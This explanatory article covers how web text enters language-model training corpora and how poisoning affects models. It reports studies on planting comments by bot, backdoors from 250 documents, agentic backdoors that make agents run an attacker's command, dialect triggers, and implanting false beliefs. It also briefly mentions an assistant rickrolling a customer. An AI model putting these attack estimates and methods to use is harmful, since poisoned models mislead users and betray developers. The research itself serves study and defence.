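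The final pretraining mix contained 3.15 billion web documents, about 1.2% of the starting number. A distinct page had a better than 1.2% chance of being included, because Common Crawl visits many pages repeatedly and the starting number counts every visit. The developers also repeated the pages with the highest quality scores up to seven times, so a text planted on one of those pages could appear in the mix several times. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach, so other developers have begun to copy it.

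Posted text is slow to enter a training corpus. Olmo 3 came out in late 2025, but its pretraining data included no web text from that year, and its copy of Wikipedia dated from March 2023. A joke that spread widely online in the spring of 2025 could not have been in that data.

Many pages drop out before any filtering takes place. Zhang and colleagues, who traced the output of anti-AI tools, checked eight public web addresses that Reddit users had said were serving such material. Common Crawl's data from the first half of 2026 contained material from only three of them, 564 distinct documents in total. Of the other five, one site blocked AI crawlers and one returned only a "too many requests" error. Another assembled its text in the visitor's browser, so Common Crawl stored the page without the text.

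### The odds for an automated comment

In July 2026 Graf and colleagues, most of them at the University of Washington, published a method called HalfLife for estimating inclusion probability, the chance that a text posted on the web ends up in a finished training corpus. They applied it to comments that bots post on other people's web pages. The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

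The vertical bar means "given that". A page is injectable if outsiders can add text to it. The second term is the chance that a comment is still there after a crawler saves the page and a program converts it to plain text. The third is the chance that the page then passes the developer's filters.

To estimate the first term, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl collection for signs of a comment section. For the other terms, they used saved copies of pages with comments, so they posted nothing on real websites. They replaced the comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the tools that Olmo 3's developers had used.

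| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page takes comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them. If 0.13% of attempts succeed overall, a bot would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, which was enough for a simple backdoor in earlier experiments. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the bot would post only 6,000 to 7,000 comments.

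The estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker, because it treats every page with a comment section as open to a bot. In a separate count by the same team, only about 23% of pages with comments accepted them from people without an account. A bot limited to those pages would need to try more than 800,000 pages. Some sites also have protections that are not visible in a saved page, and moderators delete comments. Graf and colleagues allow for a lower rate than they measured, and think automated commenting could reach between 100,000 and a million pages.

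The paper also points out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents available for Olmo 3. This comparison exaggerates the threat, because a bot would have to try every page in Common Crawl to poison 0.13% of them.

### Why the surrounding page matters

The filters let through 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of pages with planted ones, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. Most filters assess a whole document, so a 37-word comment rarely changes the result for a long article. Having a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds did not significantly improve their chances of getting through.

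Filters also do little to remove incorrect documents. Zhang and colleagues ran code from Poison Fountain, the sabotage project, through the filters of a published code corpus to test what would happen if someone uploaded it to public repositories. The filters kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. In a hand-checked sample, 66.5% of the poisoned code documents had defects before filtering, as did 65.2% of those that passed the filters.

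Results for ordinary text depended heavily on which developer's filters the researchers used. The pipeline behind the corpus C4 kept 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text, FineWeb's kept 13.0%, and the pipeline for DCLM, a stricter corpus, kept 0.1%. Most of the poison failed because it was formatted like technical documentation, not because the stricter filters detected its errors. FineWeb's and DCLM's pipelines kept less than 1% of genuine technical documentation, an even smaller share than C4's kept.

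No single inclusion probability therefore applies to all AI models. The 0.13% figure comes from one published set of filters, and commercial developers may collect and filter pages quite differently.

### When a model rewrites the page

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite planted pages in the style of Wikipedia, using more than 250 pages for each kind of poison. Strings of random characters survived on 1.2% of pages, and word-for-word repetitions of a question on 1.0%. Claims that one company was better than another survived on 65.3%.

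A fourth kind of poison paired a trigger with harmful answers. The harmful content survived rewriting in 70.0% of cases, and the trigger in 6.7%. Rewriting therefore defends well against a backdoor that depends on an odd string of characters, but poorly against a fluent false statement. A rewritten limerick about Lower Wobbleton would lose its rhymes but might well keep the custard clock. However, a rewriting model might be more likely to correct an absurd claim than a believable one about cars.

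Some training data includes posts that a model has rewritten. After the main stage of pretraining, Olmo 3's developers trained it on 100 billion tokens of selected material, 5.9% of which was questions and answers that a model had generated from Reddit threads. A joke rewritten this way could lose the replies that showed it was a joke.

### Whether planted comments change a model

Graf and colleagues also trained small models, with up to 1.3 billion weights, on planted text that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair of companies, they wrote 60 short questions with answers, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. They counted a model as favouring Citroën on a test question if it gave the pro-Citroën answer a higher probability than the same answer with the names swapped.

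The largest model favoured the chosen company in 52.5% of tests when its training data was clean, and in 63.7% when planted text made up 0.001% of the training tokens. The rate rose to 71.2% with 0.01% planted text and stayed about the same with 0.1%.

Post-training on clean conversations removed most of this effect. The largest model then favoured the chosen company in 53.6% to 54.6% of tests, depending on the amount of poison, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. Each pair of companies had only 20 test questions, so differences of two or three points may be little more than chance. When the planted text had no labels marking the question and the answer, as would be the case for most jokes, the effect disappeared in the largest model but remained in the smallest.

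The amounts of poison were also large. Olmo 3's pretraining mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, and 0.001% of that is about 59 million tokens, or more than a million comments of the length tested. To get that many included at a probability of 0.13%, a bot would have to try around 900 million pages. It doesn't follow from the study's two main results that 190,000 pages are enough to make a commercial model prefer Boeing, because the 250-document figure is for a backdoor. Praise for Boeing, like Poison Fountain's faulty code, has to compete with all the other text on its subject. A claim about an invented village would have no other text to compete with and might need far fewer copies.

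### Defences against planted comments

Developers could apply several of the study's proposed defences before training. They could remove comments when converting a page to text, or filter them separately from the article. They could give less weight to pages where anybody can post without an account. They could also compare successive crawls of the same page and treat newly added comments as riskier.

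Website owners could require accounts, flag repetitive comments and limit how often each visitor can post. WordPress, a program for running websites, was used on 85% of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings could protect a large part of the web.

Most of these measures would work less well against people than against bots. People who share a joke usually have accounts already, and each of them posts it only once or twice, perhaps in new words. Removing all comments would stop poison from both people and bots on news sites and blogs, but forums are almost entirely comments, and developers value them for their ordinary conversation.

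Graf and colleagues also warn that languages with less text online may be more exposed, because the same number of planted comments would make up a larger share of the training data. They tested only an English-language pipeline.

### What would change if people did the posting

The study models bots, so its estimate would need several changes for text that people spread by choice. The largest is to P(injectable), which the study sets to the share of crawled pages that accept comments. People post where they already talk to each other, so for them this term is close to 1. If the other terms stayed the same, 71.9% × 5.5%, or about one post in 25, would reach the corpus.

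Every page in the study came from Common Crawl, so a crawler had already fetched it. But people also share jokes in private groups and on sites that block crawlers, so an estimate for jokes needs an extra term for the chance that a crawler can reach the page. That chance may have been close to zero for most copies of the Facebook meme about health care, which people posted as status updates to their friends.

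People's posts might pass the filters more or less often than the pages in the study did. More than half of the pages that reached the study's language filters failed them, but people mostly share English jokes where others write in English, so their posts may fail less often. If every page passed the language filters and the other rates stayed the same, about 14% of pages would pass all three filters instead of 5.5%. However, a thread of one-line jokes may be too short or repetitive to pass the basic rules, and developers may remove identical copies.

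When people spread the poison, the result must also be multiplied by the share of posted copies that still contain the payload. This term was unnecessary in the study because a bot posts the payload every time.

Researchers could measure much of this without posting anything. They could collect a sample of public pages that contain a harmless old text, such as the Navy Seal copypasta, and check how many of those pages are in Common Crawl and in published corpora such as FineWeb. Without such a measurement, one in 25 is only a starting point, and the true figure could be much higher or lower.

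### Popularity as a sign of quality

People's approval can also help a text get into a training corpus, which would favour a joke that people enjoy over one that only bots repeat. The clearest case is GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on a collection of millions of web pages called WebText (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). OpenAI chose pages linked from Reddit posts that had at least 3 karma, a score based on users' votes. The company treated the score as a rough sign that people had found a link interesting, educational or just funny.

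A page could therefore enter GPT-2's training data because it made a few people laugh. A handful of friends or fake accounts could also give a post a score of 3. But OpenAI collected the pages that the posts linked to, not the conversations on Reddit, so a joke that appeared only in a Reddit comment would not have entered this way.

Votes have influenced later corpora less directly. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced the DCLM corpus, describes a quality filter trained on examples of good and ordinary text. The ordinary examples were random web pages. The good ones were AI-written instructions with their answers, and threads from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) adds that DCLM's developers used the Reddit answers with the highest karma.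 The filter then scored other pages by how closely their words and two-word phrases resembled those in the good examples.

This filter learned from readers' votes what a well-liked explanation looks like, but it has no data on a new page's popularity, so a million shares would not raise a joke's score. The joke would score well only if it read like a helpful answer, which a false answer can do as easily as a true one.

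Several developers have used the filter or built on it, so the preferences of one forum's voters have shaped the training data of several models. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a corpus built with it and a second classifier, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports testing it for a predecessor of Olmo 3. Olmo 3's developers trained a new filter, again partly on r/ExplainLikeImFive, and added chatbot conversations to its examples. Beam's developers trained their own filter and used DCLM's as the baseline.

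The number of copies may also indicate a text's quality. According to *Olmo 3*, earlier research found that text with more duplicates tended to be slightly better. Its developers lost that information when they removed duplicates, and they repeated pages according to quality scores instead. Being copied thousands of times therefore gave a text no direct advantage in that corpus.

### Licensed data and blocked crawlers

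Large AI companies also buy access to sites where people post jokes. Reddit and Google announced a licensing deal in February 2024, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025). The deal lets Google train its models on Reddit's content, and Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI has a similar right. Reddit then restricted access for companies without a deal. 404 Media reported that this also kept new Reddit posts out of most search engines other than Google.

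These arrangements may change soon. In July 2026, Reddit was considering stopping Google from training on its content, according to EMARKETER's *Reddit reportedly weighs ending Google content licensing deal*. In October 2026, MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* reported that Reddit planned to retire its RSS feeds (automatic lists of new posts) in November and to end access in March 2027 to an older service that lets outside programs collect public data. Companies with existing agreements would keep them.

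A company that licenses Reddit's data will almost certainly receive a given post, so whether the post enters its training corpus depends mainly on its filters. A developer who relies on Common Crawl may never receive the same post unless somebody copies it to another site. A joke that stays on Reddit could therefore affect some companies' models and not others'.

Other websites are also blocking AI crawlers. Zhang and colleagues cite figures showing that more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, had chosen to do so by July 2025. Between 2023 and 2024, more than 28% of the most important and actively maintained sources in C4 became fully off limits. Blocking keeps everything on those sites out of training data, including any poison. If careful site owners block crawlers more often than neglectful ones, planted comments could make up a larger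 share of what developers can still collect for free.

### Images, songs, videos and news stories

The form of a meme largely determines whether its words reach a text corpus at all. The table compares the main routes.

| Form | How its words can enter | What may keep them out |
|---|---|---|
| Copied text | Directly, from any page a crawler can read | Blocked sites, short pages, removal of duplicates |
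| Image meme | Captions, comments and typed descriptions | Words inside the image are not part of the page's text |
| Song | Typed lyrics and quotations | Short pages and repeated choruses |
| Video | Typed or automatic transcripts | Transcripts that load only in a browser |
| Joke quoted in the news | The text of the article | Publishers' blocks and some quality filters |

Text copied into a page has the simplest route into a corpus because the words are already in the page. Other words that a visitor sees may be missing from the file a crawler saves. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising spaces on 330,567 saved pages and found no text advertisements. Advertising networks fill the spaces after the page opens in a browser, but Common Crawl saves the page before then. When the team opened 10,000 of the pages in a browser, most of the advertisements appeared in separate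 frames whose contents a program could not read from the main page. Jokes that a website loads from a social network in a similar way may be lost too.

Olmo 3 was pretrained on web pages, academic papers, code, mathematics and encyclopedias. The sources included no collection of images or videos, so an image meme could enter mainly through what people had typed about it. Academic papers were 13.6% of the mix, and they sometimes quote memes in full. For example, the research paper that traced the health-care meme from Facebook includes its text.

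Olmo 3's rules removed short documents and documents with a lot of internal repetition, so they may filter out a page of song lyrics, which is often short and repeats the chorus. Two lines of the same song might be more likely to get through if a fan quotes them in a long blog post. Spoken jokes depend on a transcript unless the developer trains on sound or converts speech to text. A transcript that opens only when a visitor clicks a button could easily be missing from a saved page. Published research on poisoning has concentrated on typed text, so these judgements about songs and videos are based on how the filters work, not on measured results.

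News coverage puts new copies of a joke on long, well-written pages, but some filters score such pages low. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a filter trained in the same way as DCLM's and reports that it gave many clear, informative documents almost no chance of being high quality, apparently because news articles do not look like questions and answers. A developer who used such a filter could discard an article that debunks a joke and keep a forum post that presents the joke as helpful advice.

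## What happens to text that appears in thousands of copies

A joke that gets past the filters on thousands of pages may still reach the model only a few times, because developers remove most repeated text before training. They call this deduplication, and they do it mainly to save computing time and stop models from memorising particular passages. It also works against poison that spreads as identical copies, but less well when people reword a text or post it in the middle of a longer page.

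### Identical documents

The simplest deduplication method computes a short code, called a fingerprint, from each document's text and keeps one document per fingerprint. *RefinedGAW* (2026), which describes a corpus of German academic web pages, reports that this step reduced 786 million documents to 111 million. Almost a third of the remaining texts had appeared in at least two crawls, so some of the repetition came from crawlers revisiting the same pages.

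In that corpus, two fingerprints match only if the texts are exactly the same, including punctuation. If every Facebook post of the health-care meme had been a separate web page, this step would have left one copy of each version, however popular. How often the payload appeared in the corpus would then have depended on how many versions contained it, not on how many people had posted it.

### Similar documents

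Developers usually also look for near-duplicates, copies that differ in a few words. For *Olmo 3*, removing exact copies cut the collection by about two thirds, and removing near-duplicates cut the rest by about a quarter. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a paper on a Somali-language corpus, describes the usual method. A program splits each text into overlapping three-word sequences and counts how many of them two texts share. The table applies this method to an invented copypasta, ignoring punctuation and capital letters.

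| Version | Text | Three-word sequences | Shared with version 1 | Overlap with version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The church clock in Lower Wobbleton runs on custard, and every Sunday the vicar tops it up with a silver spoon. | 19 | 19 | 100% |
| 2 | The church clock in Lower Wobbleton runs on custard, and every Sunday the vicar tops it up with a silver ladle. | 19 | 18 | 90% |
| 3 | In Lower Wobbleton the church clock runs on custard, and the vicar refills it every Sunday. | 14 | 4 | 14% |

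The overlap is the Jaccard similarity, the number of sequences that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Versions 1 and 2 share 18 of 20 sequences, a similarity of 0.90. Versions 1 and 3 share 4 of 29, a similarity of 0.14. The Somali corpus's developers treated a similarity of 0.80 or more as duplication, so they would have kept only one of the first two versions. They would also have kept version 3, even though it makes the same claim about custard.

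Nobody can compare every pair of documents in a large corpus, since ten billion documents make about 50 billion billion pairs. A method called MinHash estimates similarity without comparing full documents. A hash function turns each three-word sequence into a random-looking number that is always the same for that sequence, and the program records the smallest number in each document. Every distinct sequence in a pair of documents is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two recorded numbers match only if that sequence is in both documents. The chance of a match is therefore the Jaccard similarity. With 64 hash functions, as in the Somali corpus, the share of matches between versions 1 and 2 would usually be within about 0.04 of their true similarity.

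The program then divides each document's 64 numbers into 16 groups of four. It compares two documents in full only if all four numbers match in at least one group. For documents with similarity s, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − s⁴)¹⁶

The program is practically certain to compare versions 1 and 2, but has only about a 0.6% chance of comparing versions 1 and 3.

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) linked all matching pairs of documents and grouped all documents connected by a chain of links. Two versions with little in common can therefore end up in the same group if enough intermediate versions connect them. A meme that changed gradually could be reduced to a single document, and the payload would survive only if the program happened to keep a version that contained it.

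### Copies inside longer pages

These methods compare whole documents, but people often post jokes on pages with a lot of other text. Suppose the same 38-word comment appears on two otherwise different pages of 500 words each. The pages share 36 of 960 three-word sequences, an overlap of under 4%, so these methods would keep both. Graf and colleagues don't explain why removing duplicate documents made no difference to the planted comments in their study, but low overlap is the probable reason, because each comment was on a different page.

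To find repeated passages, Lee and colleagues joined all the documents into one long text. They sorted every position in it alphabetically by the text that starts there, so that identical passages ended up next to each other. Sorting "banana" this way gives a list that begins "a", "ana", "anana", with the two occurrences of "ana" side by side. When two documents shared a passage of at least 50 tokens, the program removed it from one of them. Many one-line jokes are shorter than that, but a much lower limit would also delete common phrases and ordinary quotations.

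*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes three ways to treat a repeated passage. Developers can cut it out, leave it in place but skip it during training, or drop the whole document if too much of it is repeated. Cutting out a copypasta may leave a thread of replies without the joke they refer to.

### Corpora that keep several copies

Deduplication doesn't always leave just one copy. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), FineWeb's developers ran MinHash separately on each of 96 crawls, so a page that stayed online throughout could appear up to 96 times. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which describes a manufacturing corpus drawn from FineWeb, reports that many duplicates remained. Its developers ran MinHash again and then used software that compares documents by meaning, which together removed about 80% of the selected documents. Software that compares meaning might recognise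 version 3 of the copypasta as a copy of the others.

Some developers remove the extra copies of a text, then use the number of copies to decide how often to repeat the one they kept. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a scheme by Tang and colleagues that includes a text three times if it had two to five copies and ten times if it had more than 1,000. FineWeb2's developers found that the most-copied documents were usually poor, as were documents with no copies. They repeated texts up to ten times if texts with a similar number of copies tended to be good, and included texts only once if their filters rejected that group more often than average.

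*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), the paper on a corpus of European Portuguese, recommends giving more weight to texts with more copies, but limits the weight of very large groups of copies because they are probably spam or standard notices. In such a corpus, a joke with a moderate number of copies would gain some weight, and one with a million copies would gain little more.

### The most repeated text on the web

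Software and page templates produce most of the heavily repeated text in these corpora. Lee and colleagues found one garbled 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times in C4, a corpus whose developers had already removed many duplicates. The largest group of near-duplicates contained 250,933 documents. Much of this text looked computer-generated, with only the names of places, products or dates changed from page to page. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that the most common ten-token sequences in several corpora were rows of punctuation and standard notices, such as invitations to follow the responses to a blog post.

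At least one meme is also common. *The Pile* (2021), the paper on an 825-gigabyte training corpus, reports that the 1,000 most frequent 13-word sequences in Common Crawl each occurred at least 20,000 times. Most were punctuation, code or notices. The paper mentions a high count for repetitions of "the cake is a lie", a joke from the 2007 video game *Portal*, but doesn't give the number. The phrase has only five words, so these sequences came from people writing it several times in a row. A few pages full of it could have produced a high count.

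Nobody appears to have published a count of how often a longer copypasta, such as the Navy Seal rant, occurs in an open corpus, although this would take little more than a text search. Counting copies before and after deduplication would show how many copies of a real meme survive.

### Repetition and memorisation

The number of surviving copies matters because models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* defines verbatim memorisation as generating long passages that exactly match passages in the training data. Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion weights. When the models generated text without a prompt, more than 1% of the tokens belonged to passages copied from the training data. Models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text a tenth as often and predicted new text just as well.

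In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues gave models the opening of a passage from The Pile and checked whether they reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. Each passage appeared between 2 and 900 times in the corpus. Models rarely completed passages with only a few copies, but the rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of copies doubled. Larger models completed more passages, as did models given longer openings. A model with 6 billion weights completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens and 65% when given 450. These rates are higher than for ordinary training text because the researchers chose many heavily repeated passages.

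Repeating a passage in training data can increase how often a model generates it by much more than the number of copies would suggest. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, cites a 2022 study in which models generated a passage that appeared ten times about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. If that holds for a copypasta, removing nine of every ten copies would reduce recitation to far less than a tenth of its previous rate.

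### Memorising from near-copies

People often change a meme as they copy it, so it matters whether near-copies reinforce each other. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested this on a pretrained model with 1.3 billion weights. They generated 100 artificial passages of 100 tokens each, inserted each one ten times into a different book, and trained the model further on those books.

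To measure memorisation, they compared these passages with 100 similar ones that the model had never seen. For each passage, they divided the model's prediction error by that of a second model, to adjust for some passages being easier to predict. A low ratio suggests that the model has seen the passage. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen inserted passage has a lower ratio than a randomly chosen unseen one. It would be 0.5 if the model had memorised nothing and 1 if every inserted passage had a lower ratio than every unseen one.

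| What the model saw | Score |
|---|---|
| Ten identical copies | 0.90 |
| Ten copies with 4 of 100 tokens changed | 0.87 |
| Ten copies with 32 of 100 tokens changed | 0.68 |
| One copy | 0.59 |

Each set of altered copies contained the original and nine variants. Small changes reduced memorization very little, apparently because the model pieced the passage together from fragments the copies shared. The researchers call this mosaic memory. The comparison between exact and altered copies is more informative than the scores, which can't be carried over to pretraining because ten copies in 100 books make up a much larger share of the data than ten copies on the web.

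*The mosaic memory of large language models* (2026), by the same researchers, reports similar results in four models from different developers. A copy with 10 of its 100 tokens changed added 60% to 65% as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and a copy with half its tokens changed added 13% to 19% as much. Paraphrases written by other language models added 13% to 34% as much. A copy with 15 tokens replaced at random, which often made it nonsensical, added more than any of the paraphrases, so the models were mostly memorising words rather than meaning. Ntumba's university news article about the study, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), therefore goes too far in suggesting that reworded text can count nearly as much as exact copies.

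Near-copies are common in training data. In 2024 Shilov and colleagues examined 2,000 passages that occurred 32 to 1,024 times in The Pile, and almost 30% had at least one near-copy differing by at most 4 tokens. The true figure is probably higher, because they searched only among passages that were themselves repeated. Their later study used SlimPajama, whose developers had already removed similar documents. Passages with 1,000 exact copies in that corpus also had, on average, more than 20,000 near-copies, some with up to half their tokens changed. Many came from templates, such as Wikipedia's articles on French communes, rather than from people copying each other. Even so, the small changes people make when they copy a meme probably weaken deduplication more than they weaken memorisation.

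A model's ability to recite a text is also imperfect evidence that its training corpus contained an exact copy. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* warns against relying only on shared word sequences to decide what a model was trained on.

### Song lyrics in court

Song lyrics provide some of the best evidence that commercial models memorise popular text. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany. In response to simple requests, ChatGPT had reproduced much of the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole. The court found that the models had memorised the lyrics, because the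 outputs were too long and complex to match them by chance. It treated this memorisation as copying under copyright law. The ruling was open to appeal.

The court's finding was about what the models had learned in training, not what they looked up on the web. Filters may remove many pages of lyrics, but OpenAI's training data evidently contained enough copies of these songs for the models to learn them. The case doesn't show how many copies that took. Fans and lyrics sites repeatedly post the words of famous songs, often with small differences, so one would expect models to memorise them. Showing that popularity was the cause would require testing ChatGPT with the same requests about obscure songs.

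Models can memorise much longer texts too. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the *New York Times* filed 127 pages of examples in which GPT-4 reproduced large parts of the newspaper's articles when prompted with their opening sentences. The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026) reports that researchers at Stanford and Yale found large portions of books in models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

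### Reciting a text and repeating its claims

A model that can recite a text doesn't necessarily present its claims as true. A chatbot might complete "The church clock in Lower Wobbleton runs on" with "custard", but explain that the clock is a joke when asked about the village. A model trained on hundreds of retellings might instead give the custard clock as a fact without being able to recite any of them. A model can also act on a text, as Lindy's assistant did when it rickrolled a customer without quoting the song.

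Memorisation tests measure only whether a model can recite a text. Graf and colleagues came closer to measuring belief by testing whether models favoured Citroën on new questions. A model could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other, so the lyrics case is weak evidence that a false claim's popularity would lead a chatbot to treat it as true.

Retellings of a false claim may matter more than the research on memorisation suggests. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) found that texts with the same meaning, such as translations, act increasingly like exact duplicates as models become more capable. This need not contradict the finding by Shilov and colleagues that models mostly memorise words, because they tested recall of particular passages in fairly small models and caution that larger models trained from scratch may depend more on meaning. Most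 deduplication removes repeated wording but leaves retellings in place. It therefore probably protects a model better against reciting a copypasta than against learning a false claim that thousands of people have put in their own words.

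## What poisoned text does to a model

Poisoned text that survives filtering and deduplication can plant a backdoor in a model, teach it a false claim, make it generally less capable or change how it acts as an AI assistant. Researchers have produced all four effects, mostly in small models, using between 250 and several million documents. A popular joke could easily reach 250 copies, but the effect produced with 250 documents was a backdoor, which a joke is least suited to carry.

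### A backdoor from 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred tokens of gibberish. The researchers wanted a model that would produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise write normally.

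The researchers measured success by perplexity, which indicates how hard a text is to predict. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting each token was, on average, as hard as picking among 10 equally likely ones. They considered a backdoor successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the backdoor failed.

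The amount of clean text hardly affected how well the poisoning worked. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but 250 poisoned documents worked about equally well on both. Those documents contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for the largest models.

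The researchers also taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But the backdoor slowly weakened as the researchers kept training the model on clean text. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training. They chose gibberish because they could measure it straight after pretraining, and it may be easier to teach than anything an attacker would want. Anthropic, which took part in the research, describes the result as one about "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

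### Backdoors in finished agents

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested whether a more dangerous backdoor could survive the whole training process. The researchers pretrained models with up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker had chosen. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each task and counted the attack as successful if the command appeared in any of them.

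The largest model's backdoor worked on 92.7% of tasks when the trigger was ordinary text that could turn up in users' own requests, but on only 10.5% when it was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant in text the agent reads. Larger models were more vulnerable to both kinds of trigger. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and the poison did not reduce their scores on ordinary tests, so a developer would have had no reason to suspect them.

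Much smaller amounts of poison had little effect. With the rare string and 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the agent produced the command on 1.4% of tasks. With 20 times more poison, it did so on 0.8%. The researchers trained only one model at each of these rates, so the difference is probably due to chance. They did not test the more effective trigger with so little poison. Even so, 250 documents are not enough for some backdoors. The number needed depends on the behaviour, the trigger and what the developer does after pretraining.

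### Why a joke is a poor carrier for a backdoor

People might share a joke 250 times in an afternoon, but not the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used, which averaged 1,680 tokens, much of it gibberish. These documents also differed from one another, so deduplication would probably have kept them, whereas it would reduce thousands of copies of one joke to a few. Copying and automatic rewriting also tend to destroy exact triggers. A bot, by contrast, can produce as many different documents as its operator wants.

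A trigger can be broader than an exact phrase. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) used a dialect as the trigger. They fine-tuned models (trained finished models further) on questions in African American Vernacular English paired with offensive answers. The models then gave more offensive answers to other questions in that dialect, while their answers to the same questions in standard American English changed comparatively little.

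A style can survive copying better than a phrase can. People who rewrite the Navy Seal rant in a pirate's voice change most of its words but keep the boasting. This makes a backdoor in a meme more conceivable than the research on exact triggers suggests. But Abbas and colleagues put pairs of questions and answers directly into the fine-tuning data of models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights. Someone who posts a joke on the web can't do that, and the experiment doesn't show that a style would work as a trigger after pretraining.

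### When clean text makes poison stronger

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed in November that clean text can make poison more effective instead of diluting it, whereas Souly and colleagues found that clean text made no difference. In one of the paper's experiments, small models learned to answer requests for the name of a bird. In the 600 poisoned examples, the request always came from a user with the same first name, and the answer was an obsolete American bird name from 1838.

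After fine-tuning on these examples alone, the models answered that user's questions on other subjects as a 19th-century person would at most 10% of the time. The researchers then added 20,000 clean examples in which other users received current bird names. The rate for the first user rose to 72% in one model and 77% in another, and stayed low for everyone else.

According to the researchers, the user's name and the question about birds always occur together in the poisoned examples, so training can't separate their effects. Training mostly links the old-fashioned manner to the question, and that link has no effect on other subjects. The clean examples show the same question with modern answers, which leaves the user's name as the only thing that predicts the old-fashioned ones. Clean text therefore strengthens the poison only if it resembles it, and general instructions had no effect in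 the bird experiment.

A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by itself could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless. The consequences for jokes on the web are less clear, because Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned small models and did not test pretraining. A pretraining corpus contains clean text on almost every subject, so any contrast that would strengthen a poisoned joke's effect is probably already present. The experiment is more useful for deciding how to test data than for estimating how many copies of a joke would be needed to affect a model.

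### False claims that models accept

Jokes are better suited to carrying false claims than to carrying backdoors, because a false claim can survive rewording and needs no trigger. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply a model can come to believe a false claim. They checked whether the model used the claim in related tasks, kept to it when challenged, and represented it internally the way it represents true statements. These tests can distinguish a model that treats a claim as true from one that can only recite it.

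Researchers chose 24 false claims, including that cakes normally bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. For each claim, they had AI write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the claim were true. They then fine-tuned a model with 70 billion weights on a mix of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. When asked to write software for a smart oven, the model trained on the cake claim used the wrong temperature. Most of the false claims also persisted through four rounds of argument with another AI model that pointed out the contradictions.

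Models learned false claims less firmly when the claims contradicted basic knowledge. A model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find the error in a text. The model also represented such claims differently from true ones internally, though the difference was smaller for more plausible claims. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a measure of whether a model internally marks a statement as false. By this measure, a model that had learned a false claim from documents showed no more sign of marking it as false than an ordinary model recalling a true fact.

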